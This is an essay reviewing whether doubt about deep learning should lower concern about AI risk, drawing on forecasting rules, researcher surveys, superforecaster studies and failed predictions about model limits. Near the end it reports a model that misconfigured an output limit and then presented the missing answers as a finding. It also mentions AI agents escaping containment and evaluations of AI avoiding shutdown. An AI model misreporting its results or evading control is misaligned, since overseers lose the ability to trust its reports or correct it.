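In AI research, a doctorate takes about five years, a generation of chips a few years, and a funding boom perhaps ten. None of these time scales limits the wait for a new idea as firmly as old age limits a dog's life, so Alexander's rule is a reasonable starting point for someone with no better model. But the 25% chance of a new idea within three years could just as easily be 10% or 40%.

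A harder problem is that the rule predicts an advance as large as the transformer, which may not be the advance AGI needs. Every landmark on the list was a great success, but none was enough for AGI. But people often recognise a landmark only years later, so the next one may already have been published. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, and few readers at the time would have predicted ChatGPT from it.

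### If AGI needs two advances

Some skeptics think that LLMs lack several things, such as continual learning and the ability to plan with a model of the world. Suppose AGI needs two advances, each as large as the transformer, and researchers cannot begin looking for the second until they have the first. The chance of one within five years is 36%. If the two have separate unknown rates, the chance of both is only about 8%:

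∫₀⁵ [9/(9 + x)²] · [(5 − x)/(14 − x)] dx ≈ 0.08

Here x is the number of years until the first advance. The first bracket is the probability density for that advance arriving after x years, and the second is the chance that the other advance follows in the remaining time.

The chance is about 13% if both advances share one unknown rate, because a quick first success would then suggest that such advances are common. Either way, the skeptic's best reply to Alexander is that AGI may need more than one missing idea. Alexander has shown that one might turn up soon, but a skeptic who thinks AGI needs two or three can accept his rule and still think AGI is unlikely within five years.

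The reply is much weaker over a longer period. The chance of two advances by 2050 is between 45% and 53%, compared with 73% for one. Needing a second advance therefore removes most of the five-year probability but only about a third of the probability by 2050.

### How quickly laboratories would switch

Alexander argues that the next new method will take less time to develop than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres needed for that now exist. He also thinks companies have little reason to risk a new method while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stopped improving, he expects there would be "a few months of confusion" while companies tried existing proposals, and then progress would resume from where it had stopped. On this view, extending the trend in LLMs gives the best forecast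 of AI progress, even for someone who thinks LLMs will fail.

The five years included more than scaling. Alexander's own list gives training on human feedback as its entry for 2022. In this method, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer, which turned a system that continued text into one that answered questions. Developers also had to find out that scaling worked, by building GPT-2 and GPT-3 and seeing what they could do. A new method would probably need similar discoveries, and hardware overhang would speed them up but not make them unnecessary.

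The spread of deep learning after 2012 is better evidence for him. That year AlexNet, a deep network trained on two gaming graphics cards, won the main image recognition contest with an error rate of about 16%, compared with about 26% for the previous year's winner. Within two years nearly all the leading entrants used deep networks, and Google had bought the winning team's company. Products took longer to change, and Google Translate switched only in 2016. But the basic ideas behind AlexNet dated from the 1980s, so an old proposal did take over the field once the data and the chips were ready.

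However, those companies were copying a method that had just publicly beaten its rivals, whereas Alexander's stall would begin before any new method had done so. The closest precedent is the late 1980s, when expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, disappointed the companies that had bought them. Neural networks were already available, and researchers had recently popularised backpropagation, the procedure that still trains them. It still took more than 20 years, and far more data and computing power, for neural networks to become the dominant method. Companies today have the data and computing power, which makes another 20-year gap less likely, but a gap of "a few months" depends on the right proposal already existing. There is little sign of that among the transformer's current rivals, which match it without substantially exceeding it.

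Alexander's post on sigmoids contains a counterexample. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each taking over as the previous one reached its limit. The last generation stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for another. Investors would have much more reason to pay for AGI. But if LLMs stalled badly enough to bankrupt some of their developers, the survivors might have less money for untested ideas when they most needed them.

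### Jumps in other technologies

A new method might also start well ahead of where LLMs stopped. The research group AI Impacts looked for such leaps in 38 historical trends in technology, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020). The researchers measured each leap in years of progress at the old rate, minus the years since the previous record. If a record had been rising by two units a year and a machine raised it by 200 units five years after the previous record, that was 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

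AI Impacts found at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate in 20 of the 38 trends it studied. Twelve trends (32%) had a jump of at least a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend, and ten events produced all of these. The researchers treat the 32% as an upper bound because they had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and estimates that about four of the 50 (8%) would pass AI Impacts' strictest test. Even in AI Impacts' sample, which was chosen in a way that favoured jumps, the average trend had only about one such jump per thousand years.

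AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that the default chance of a large jump is quite low and that the arguments for treating AGI as an exception are unconvincing, though it doesn't rule them out. This is evidence against a *sudden* arrival, but much weaker evidence against an early one, because a new method can take over without a jump. AlexNet was the most important change of method in modern AI, yet its result was less than ten years ahead of the trend. However, AI Impacts had only two earlier years of contest results to compare it with.

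The same data also count against Alexander's claim that progress would resume at the old rate. AI Impacts found that the airspeed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until a new British jet broke it in 1956, then by 129 a year. The temperature at which materials could superconduct (carry electricity without resistance) rose about 14 times faster after the discovery of a new family of materials in the 1980s. If skeptics are right about LLMs and a new AI method has a similar effect, a slow decade could be followed by much faster progress than before.

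Most people would name the atomic bomb as the largest leap, and AI Impacts measures it as about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and within a day or so had thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split others. He did not know of an element that would react this way. Other scientists discovered the splitting of uranium in December 1938, a team in Chicago ran a chain reaction four years later, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

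Computers took far longer. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, with a memory, a separate arithmetic unit and programs on punched cards, but he never finished building it. ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, started running in 1945, more than a century later. Babbage had most of the idea, but he lacked cheap precision parts, patient funders and customers who urgently needed the machine.

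AI developers in 2026 have the money, machines and customers that Babbage lacked, so a delay like his seems unlikely once somebody has the idea. But they lack a theory like the one physicists had in 1939, which was good enough to calculate whether the thing could work. For a skeptic who thinks the central idea is still missing, the better comparison is Szilard's position in 1933. The discovery he needed came five years later, but nobody at the time had a good reason to predict five years rather than fifty. Both stories are famous because of how they ended, so they show what is possible but little about what is typical.

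### AGI by 2032

In October 2025 Byrnes argued online with another skeptic about LLMs over how low an estimate this uncertainty allows. The skeptic put the chance of AGI within seven years at far less than 0.1%, lower than the chance that Jill Stein of the US Green Party would win the presidency in 2028. Most of the skeptic's case concerned the weaknesses of LLMs, which Byrnes didn't dispute. He objected to the claim that a better method, even if somebody discovered it soon, was extremely unlikely to lead to AGI within the seven years. Byrnes wrote that if the skeptic had said under 20%, they would have agreed closely enough that he wouldn't have replied. He considered under 0.1% indefensible, although his own median date for AGI was somewhat later than 2032.

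Byrnes asked the skeptic to imagine hearing in 2018 that a method known from a paper or two would pass doctoral exams in every field and solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems within seven years, a prediction that would have sounded absurd at the time. He thought a sensible starting estimate was a 50% chance that a new method would go from obscure papers to AGI within seven years, since some things in AI take less time and others take more.

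The skeptic replied that LLMs had progressed quickly in those seven years but had not become AGI, so the example did not show that seven years is enough. The skeptic gave slower examples, such as the four decades between the invention of backpropagation around 1970 and AlexNet. LeCun, who has every reason to be optimistic about his own programme, said in 2024 that it would need at least a decade and probably much more. Byrnes answered that nobody knows when to start counting, because the method that eventually works may already have been in development for ten years.

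The skeptic's examples are good reasons to think seven years is on the short side. They would support an estimate well below Byrnes's even odds, but not one as low as 0.1%. The skeptic also conceded that nobody can know whether someone has already thought of the right method, and that its development time is irreducibly uncertain. Someone who believes that can't also be nearly certain it will take more than seven years.

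The skeptic was more than 95% sure of the estimate, which leaves a chance of up to 5% that it is wrong. If AGI by 2032 has a 10% chance in that case, that possibility alone contributes as much as 0.5% to the overall probability, five times the skeptic's limit of 0.1%.

Alexander's rule gives a similar result. It implies a 25% chance of another transformer-sized advance by the end of 2029. If there is a 25% chance that such an advance is the one AGI needs, and a 25% chance that three years are then enough to develop it, the combined probability is about 1.6%. The last two figures are invented, but even if each were 10%, the result would be 0.25%, which is still above the skeptic's limit. Neither result includes the chance that LLMs succeed after all.

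A 1.6% chance of AGI by 2032 is much lower than the estimate of anyone who had expected it by then. If AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, the risk from AGI that arrives by 2032 is about 0.3%. The skeptic said that someone could consistently think AGI very unlikely by 2032 and still want work on its dangers to begin 50 years before it arrives, and did not claim that the low estimate would settle whether to prepare.

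## What surveys and forecasting studies show about doubt and concern

Many AI researchers, like the skeptic who argued with Byrnes, seem to separate doubt about today's methods from the case for preparing. It is harder to tell whether that doubt is why some researchers worry less.

### What AI researchers say

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked the same people about the route to AGI and about AI danger. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Only 27% agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

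If 73% of respondents did not agree that existing methods can produce AGI, and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, then at least 50% were in both groups, though some of the 73% were neutral rather than doubtful. By the same arithmetic, at least 19% said both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned. Respondents could consistently hold both views if they feared weaker AI, or wanted specialists to work on a problem that everyone else could ignore.

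Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. More people might have agreed that existing methods could produce a less capable system.

The average ratings differed between professions:

| Statement | Everyone | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
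| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers had the most faith in existing methods and were by far the most worried, so doubt does seem to go with lower concern. But this pattern seems to depend on only seven safety researchers, since all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh. Most came from a fellowship in AI safety, which people are unlikely to join unless they are already worried. The pattern mostly disappears between academics and people in industry. People in industry doubted existing methods slightly more than academics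 did and were more likely to call the risks overstated, but they were less likely to say that AGI is too far away.

Field also drew a network of correlations of at least 0.25 between beliefs. People who thought that AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that someone could always turn them off and that the risks were overstated. The statement about existing methods does not appear in the network. Concern may therefore depend more on whether people expect AI to have goals, and whether anyone could stop it, than on how they expect developers to build it. This is weak evidence, because the network also omits the statement that AGI is too far away, which Field describes as highly correlated with other beliefs. The paper plots detailed correlations for only two of the nine statements, and neither is the one about existing methods.

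Some respondents are less concerned about AI danger because they doubt that deep learning leads to general AI. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another thought neural methods could never produce AGI, but worried about people using them in unsuitable places, such as directly controlling a vehicle. A third complained, as Byrnes does, that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about LLMs.

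Field prefers a different explanation for low concern, that many researchers have not encountered the arguments. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis about why machines might seek power, or knew only its name. People more familiar with the thesis were less likely to think the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view.

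### How widespread the doubt is

A larger survey found about as much doubt. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported in AAAI (2025) that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 475 people took part. The 24 researchers who led the wider study pointed to weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and memory for particular events.

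The question behind the 76% covered all current approaches but asked only about scaling them up, though news stories often present the result as a verdict on LLMs. The figure therefore shows wide support for the mildest kind of doubt. It doesn't measure how many researchers think deep learning itself can't lead to general AI.

Of the same respondents, 70% opposed halting AGI research until people have a way to control it fully. By contrast, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so they do not show that anyone changed their mind.

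Worry is also common among AI researchers. Field cites an AI Impacts survey of thousands of authors in which roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. If that survey and AAAI's describe the same population, at least 16% of researchers doubt scaling and see more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Doubt about scaling is less common among people who work on AI safety. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with them from 2023 and early 2024, found that many interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be an LLM with some additions, while a handful thought it would take larger breakthroughs.

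All these percentages are rough. Mitchell told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that she ignored one survey invitation because she generally doesn't answer requests for more work from strangers. She suspects that junior researchers and people keen to make their views known are more likely to reply. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully. Answers also depend heavily on how a question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date moved by more than 69 years when a survey asked about "full automation of labor" instead of machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

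Field's survey is especially vulnerable to this problem because about 90% of the people invited did not reply. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. The 77% who wanted researchers to be concerned were fewer than 8% of the people Field emailed.

### Why a correlation would not settle the question

Even if a much better survey found that people who doubt existing methods worry less, the two beliefs might not influence each other. Suppose 50 people work in AI safety and 200 work elsewhere in AI, and 40 people in each group think existing methods can produce AGI. Whatever they think about methods, 90% of those in AI safety are worried, compared with 40% of those elsewhere. Across both groups, 43% of the doubters are worried, compared with 65% of the others, because a smaller share of the doubters work in AI safety.

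Of the 80 people who believe in existing methods, 52 (65%) are worried, compared with 73 (43%) of the 170 who don't. Doubt doesn't affect anyone's level of worry in either field. The gap appears because safety researchers are both more worried than other researchers and more confident in existing methods.

Concern about AI danger, or a lack of it, could also shape people's views of deep learning. Someone frightened by chatbots may join the AI safety field and learn from colleagues to expect AGI from LLMs, while someone who finds talk of doom embarrassing may look for reasons why LLMs will fail. Distrust of all bold predictions could also lead a person to reject both the claim that AGI is coming and the claim that it will kill everyone. A survey that found no correlation would be just as hard to interpret, because doubt might reassure half of the doubters by making AGI seem distant and alarm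 the other half by making a sudden arrival seem more likely.

Researchers could test whether doubt about deep learning reduces concern about AI danger by giving a random half of a group strong evidence that deep learning will stall, then comparing how much each half worries. Field did something similar, assigning each respondent one of four passages to read, though none argued that deep learning would fail. The passages included Russell's summary of the alignment problem and a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Opinions hardly changed, but only 87 people completed this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so it could have detected only a large effect.

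Even a perfect experiment would show only that people *make* the inference, and they might be reasoning badly.

### Reasons that people give in public

People's own defenses of their views are better evidence of whether they use the argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They used several language models to split each guest's remarks into conclusions and premises, and to supply unstated premises. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked.

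The podcast's guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. Ten speakers made one of the main optimistic arguments, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Another, Pinker's argument that machines lack drives that evolution gave people, appeared six times. On the pessimistic side, 12 speakers described a superintelligence whose goals leave no room for humans.

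So this inference, or something close to it, is one of the most popular arguments for optimism. But it accounts for only about one in nine optimistic conclusions, and some of the ten speakers may have doubted every method rather than deep learning in particular. The speakers were also all guests on one podcast, so they are not a random sample of any group.

Koçak and colleagues also compared opposing arguments in pairs to find the root disagreements that led to the others. Of the root disagreements about existential risk, 40% concerned cause and effect, 26% concerned forecasts, and 11% concerned values. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that human extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. LeCun argues that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter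 blocks junk mail. This would work only if AI became very capable, so his argument doesn't depend on his doubts about LLMs.

On the podcast, 76% of conclusions had at least one unstated supporting premise. Inferring lower concern about AI danger from skepticism about deep learning requires premises about other routes to general AI and about weaker AI, and these may often be among the unstated ones.

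### Forecasters who argued for two months

Researchers can also test what a belief depends on by asking people how they would change it if something else turned out to be true. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a study of this kind as a follow-up to its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction, forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Neither group changed the other's views much. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

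Some readers thought the participants had not engaged with each other's arguments for long enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller, more intensive follow-up that the Institute ran in April and May 2023. Eleven participants were "concerned", most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The other 11 were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament.

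The Institute called this second group "skeptics", meaning skeptics of the risk. They were not selected for doubting deep learning, so "low-risk group" is a clearer name. They spent a median of 80 hours on the project, against 31 for the concerned group. Each person had a video call with an opponent every two weeks, usually with a moderator. By the end, both groups could summarise the other side's case well.

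The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. A permanent AI takeover that left more people alive and a larger economy would not count. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, partly because some members were encouraged by how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4. The low-risk group's median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

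The two groups' median forecasts on other questions were sometimes much closer:

| Forecast | Concerned group | Low-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| "Powerful AI" by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Any of several very bad outcomes from AI, before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| The same, from 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
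| The same, from 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The same, at any time in the 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| AI replaces people as the main force deciding the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The first row matters most for skeptics about deep learning. "Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to AGI. The low-risk group was slightly *more* confident than the concerned group that it would arrive by 2100. Dividing each group's median risk of catastrophe by its median chance of powerful AI gives about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the low-risk group, a gap of around 170 times. Almost all of their disagreement was therefore about what would happen once powerful AI existed. Dividing medians is crude, but no reasonable correction would allow disagreement about arrival to explain such a large gap.

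A different doubt did matter. The low-risk group expected powerful AI to remain limited for a long time. They thought a "long tail" of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. This is why they could expect powerful AI this century but still expect it to take four centuries for AI to become dominant. Three of the 11 thought AI would probably never become dominant.

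Both the low-risk group and the concerned group included people who doubted scaling. One member of the low-risk group, under the alias Gus, was not convinced that bigger versions of existing models would become sentient, which Gus considered necessary for a risk of extinction. Gus therefore did not regard superintelligence as inevitable by 2100. Ume, in the concerned group, also thought that more computation alone would not get existing models to superintelligence, but expected a clever combination of existing ingredients to do it. Their conclusions differed because they disagreed about how much existing models lacked.

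### Agreement over a thousand years

The 1,000-year forecasts look like a clear example of doubt about timing. The low-risk group expected nearly as much eventual harm as the high-risk group, at 30% against 40%, but spread it over centuries. Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise this result, which shows that people can have low concern about 2100 and high concern about the long run.

The longer period explains only part of the agreement, because the 1,000-year question also covered many more outcomes, including the loss of half the human population and a fall in average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. In forecasts for the period before 2100, counting these broader outcomes reduced the gap between the groups from a factor of about 170 to less than 5. Extending the period to 1,000 years reduced it further, to 1.3. Most of the agreement therefore comes from counting disasters that people could survive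 and recover from. The low-risk group thought these were far more likely than extinction, largely because they thought killing *everyone* would be extremely hard.

Several members also found their own numbers alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. It would be a misreading to cite this group as evidence that good forecasters are relaxed about AI.

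### What would have changed their minds

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. They turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. Participants estimated the chance of catastrophe if each event happened, and the researchers calculated what this implied if it did not. Here are the medians for some of them:

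| Event | Concerned group, if it happens / if not | Low-risk group, if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI falls | 10% / 26% | 0.05% / 0.11% |
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 32% / 23% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.10% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | 26% / 20% | 0.50% / 0.10% |

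Of these, a fall in investment is the closest to news that deep learning has stalled. It would lead both groups to cut their estimates of the danger by more than half, which supports the modest version of the inference, that disappointing progress should lower concern. But the concerned group's estimate would still be about 200 times the low-risk group's. Investment could also fall for unrelated reasons, such as a war or a financial crisis, so a stall in the technology itself might have a different effect.

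Both groups also thought catastrophe would be more likely if there were a sudden leap in efficiency, the kind of surprise Byrnes expects from a new architecture. The median estimate of the chance of such a leap by 2030 was 15% in the concerned group and 2% in the low-risk group.

Participants disagreed about whether explosive economic growth would make catastrophe more likely. Ten of the 22 thought it would, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some expected such growth to show that people could control very powerful AI, while others expected it to show that AI was becoming powerful enough to be dangerous. A skeptic who expects no such growth might therefore be more or less worried, depending on which view they accept.

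No question explained most of the gap between the two groups. The one that would narrow it most was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Answering it would close about 5% of the gap on average, and much of that would come from the concerned group becoming slightly less concerned if evaluators found no such abilities by 2030. Several familiar questions, including whether AI would speed up US economic growth by 2030, made no difference to the median person in either group.

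According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the low-risk and concerned groups disagreed mainly about how soon AI would be far better than people at everything, how often it would develop goals that led to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Doubt about deep learning bears directly on only the first of these. The disagreements rested on different starting points, since the low-risk group began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

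The low-risk group also distrusted long theoretical arguments. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader defended the concerned group, saying anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future more reliable, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. Such distrust is a serious reason for lower concern, and it would apply just as well if LLMs became AGI next year. But it is weakened by the fact that those records mostly come from questions about the next year or two.

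Trust in colleagues also mattered. Apart from the growth question, the most informative question for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Shah, would halve their own risk estimates. If they did, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine low-risk participants who answered would not change their estimates. The low-risk group would learn more from whether other superforecasters changed their minds. If people take their views partly from those around them, beliefs about methods and beliefs about danger can spread together without either supporting the other.

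### How the tournament's forecasts have scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it did so that month. Across that result and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

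The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and the more worried group performed about equally well over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons. The accuracy of individual participants had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. These results count against the idea that superforecasters worried less because they underestimated the technology.

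The follow-up study also suggests that the low-risk participants' estimates of risk would change little if they accepted that they had badly underestimated AI's mathematical ability. They already expected powerful AI by 2100, and their median risk was 0.12% whether or not AI passed the study's test of coding ability by 2030. The mistake casts more doubt on their date of 2450 for AI's dominance, because that date depends on AI's abilities spreading slowly to the last few per cent of human work.

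A more direct test is due in 2030, the deadline for one of the tournament's questions, which asked whether Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

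## How predictions of deep learning's limits have fared

The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal in mathematics underestimated neural networks, and so have many people who work on them. Anyone who worries less about AI because they expect deep learning to fail is relying on a forecast, which deserves less trust if similar forecasts have repeatedly been wrong.

### Four limits and what became of them

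In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He argued that people don't write such things down because everyone already knows them, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this. By 2023 OpenAI's models were answering correctly when asked what happens to the object.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) lists his past mistakes. Until about 2021 he regarded LLMs as "fun toys". He thought that training on text prediction could not produce answers that stayed coherent "across more than a few paragraphs", but LLMs now write whole programs. He was also fairly certain that this training would not lead a model to build an "internal world model", and the results on that are mixed. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment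 in which researchers trained a small model on lists of Othello moves, without showing it the board or the rules, and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. In a later experiment, models gave nearly flawless driving directions for New York, but their internal maps were full of nonsensical routes.

By March 2025 Carlini could think of only one more barrier that LLMs might never cross: "LLMs can't generate new knowledge". He admitted this was hard to state precisely, because most new ideas are old ones applied to a different problem.

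LLMs crossed that barrier, in the ordinary sense of the words, in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In November a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis after 167 years. The same month, according to Herbst (2026) in *167 Years, Then a Week*, Anthropic released a proof that answers a question from the 1970s. Researchers had regarded that question as practice for a harder one, whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve.

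A narrower limit may still hold. Patel quotes Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI systems solved a Millennium problem without that ability. Both could be right, but in 2025 few skeptics would have said that a machine might solve such a problem and still lack the abilities that matter.

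The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) is tired of such revisions. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he recalls that twenty years ago he and his most skeptical colleagues would happily have said "*That* will be the time to panic" about AI agents escaping containment and hacking websites, and about AI solving Millennium problems. Both have now happened, but he says some people deny ever having doubted that they would and are waiting for the next thing before they take notice. He is working from memory, so this is weaker evidence than a dated prediction. Skeptics are also entitled to replace a refuted claim with a narrower one, but each replacement should lower their confidence in their general conclusion somewhat, and Aaronson complains that for some people it never does.

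### The ARC tests

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first ARC test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new, rather than how much it has memorised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, when Chollet and colleagues published it in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026.

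ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%.

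Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. An earlier version had scored 99.9% in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. According to the software company MindStudio, the adapted setup lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next, which older models in OpenAI's comparison could not do. The standard scores are therefore a fairer measure of progress, and they are high enough that skeptics can no longer use ARC-AGI-3 as evidence.

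Rising test scores don't establish general intelligence, and MindStudio reports that the ARC Prize team has cautioned against reading them that way. Test designers choose tasks that current models fail, and developers then work on those tasks, so a rising score partly reflects where developers focused their effort. As in Byrnes's example of chess engines, a model can improve enormously at one thing without improving at another.

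Still, skeptics had cited these puzzles as evidence that models lacked an *ability*, and models soon gained it. In CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at an MIT centre for the study of intelligence, the speaker noted that AI took until 2015 to reach human level on tests released in 1998, and that the time between a test's release and human-level performance has shrunk steadily since. ARC's designers have twice found tasks that were easy for people and almost impossible for the best models. They may well do so again, but the last gap between people and models mostly closed within a year.

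### What the best models still get wrong

Skeptics have much better evidence from tests of real work. In November 2026 Hong reported that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task drawn from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the available points and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index.

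*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% in an earlier round was still a failed task, because Epoch would have sent the work back if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. A careful research assistant would have noticed the mistake, but GPT-6 Astra did not, despite its nearly perfect scores on some of the hardest mathematics tests.

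Epoch had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. If the two rounds are comparable, the Fable models gained 17 points between reports published three weeks apart, while the Astra models gained none.

AI's scores on freelance work are also low but improving fast. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. According to The Decoder, the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a harder test, built from thousands of messages, transcripts and data files, in which Claude Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. Fable 5 is older than the best models of late 2026, so both results probably understate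 what AI can do now. But a system that fails five out of six freelance projects can't do nearly all the intellectual work that people can.

One likely reason is that LLMs don't learn on the job. A model's parameters stop changing when training ends. The model can write notes and read them later, but a month of corrections from an employer doesn't change its parameters. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that models can now learn a good deal within a task, but people also keep what they learn and build on it for years.

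People also need less practice than deep learning systems. A writer for Transformer learned to drive in a little over 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Waymo's cars also rely on neural networks, so this comparison is evidence about deep learning as a whole, not only about LLMs.

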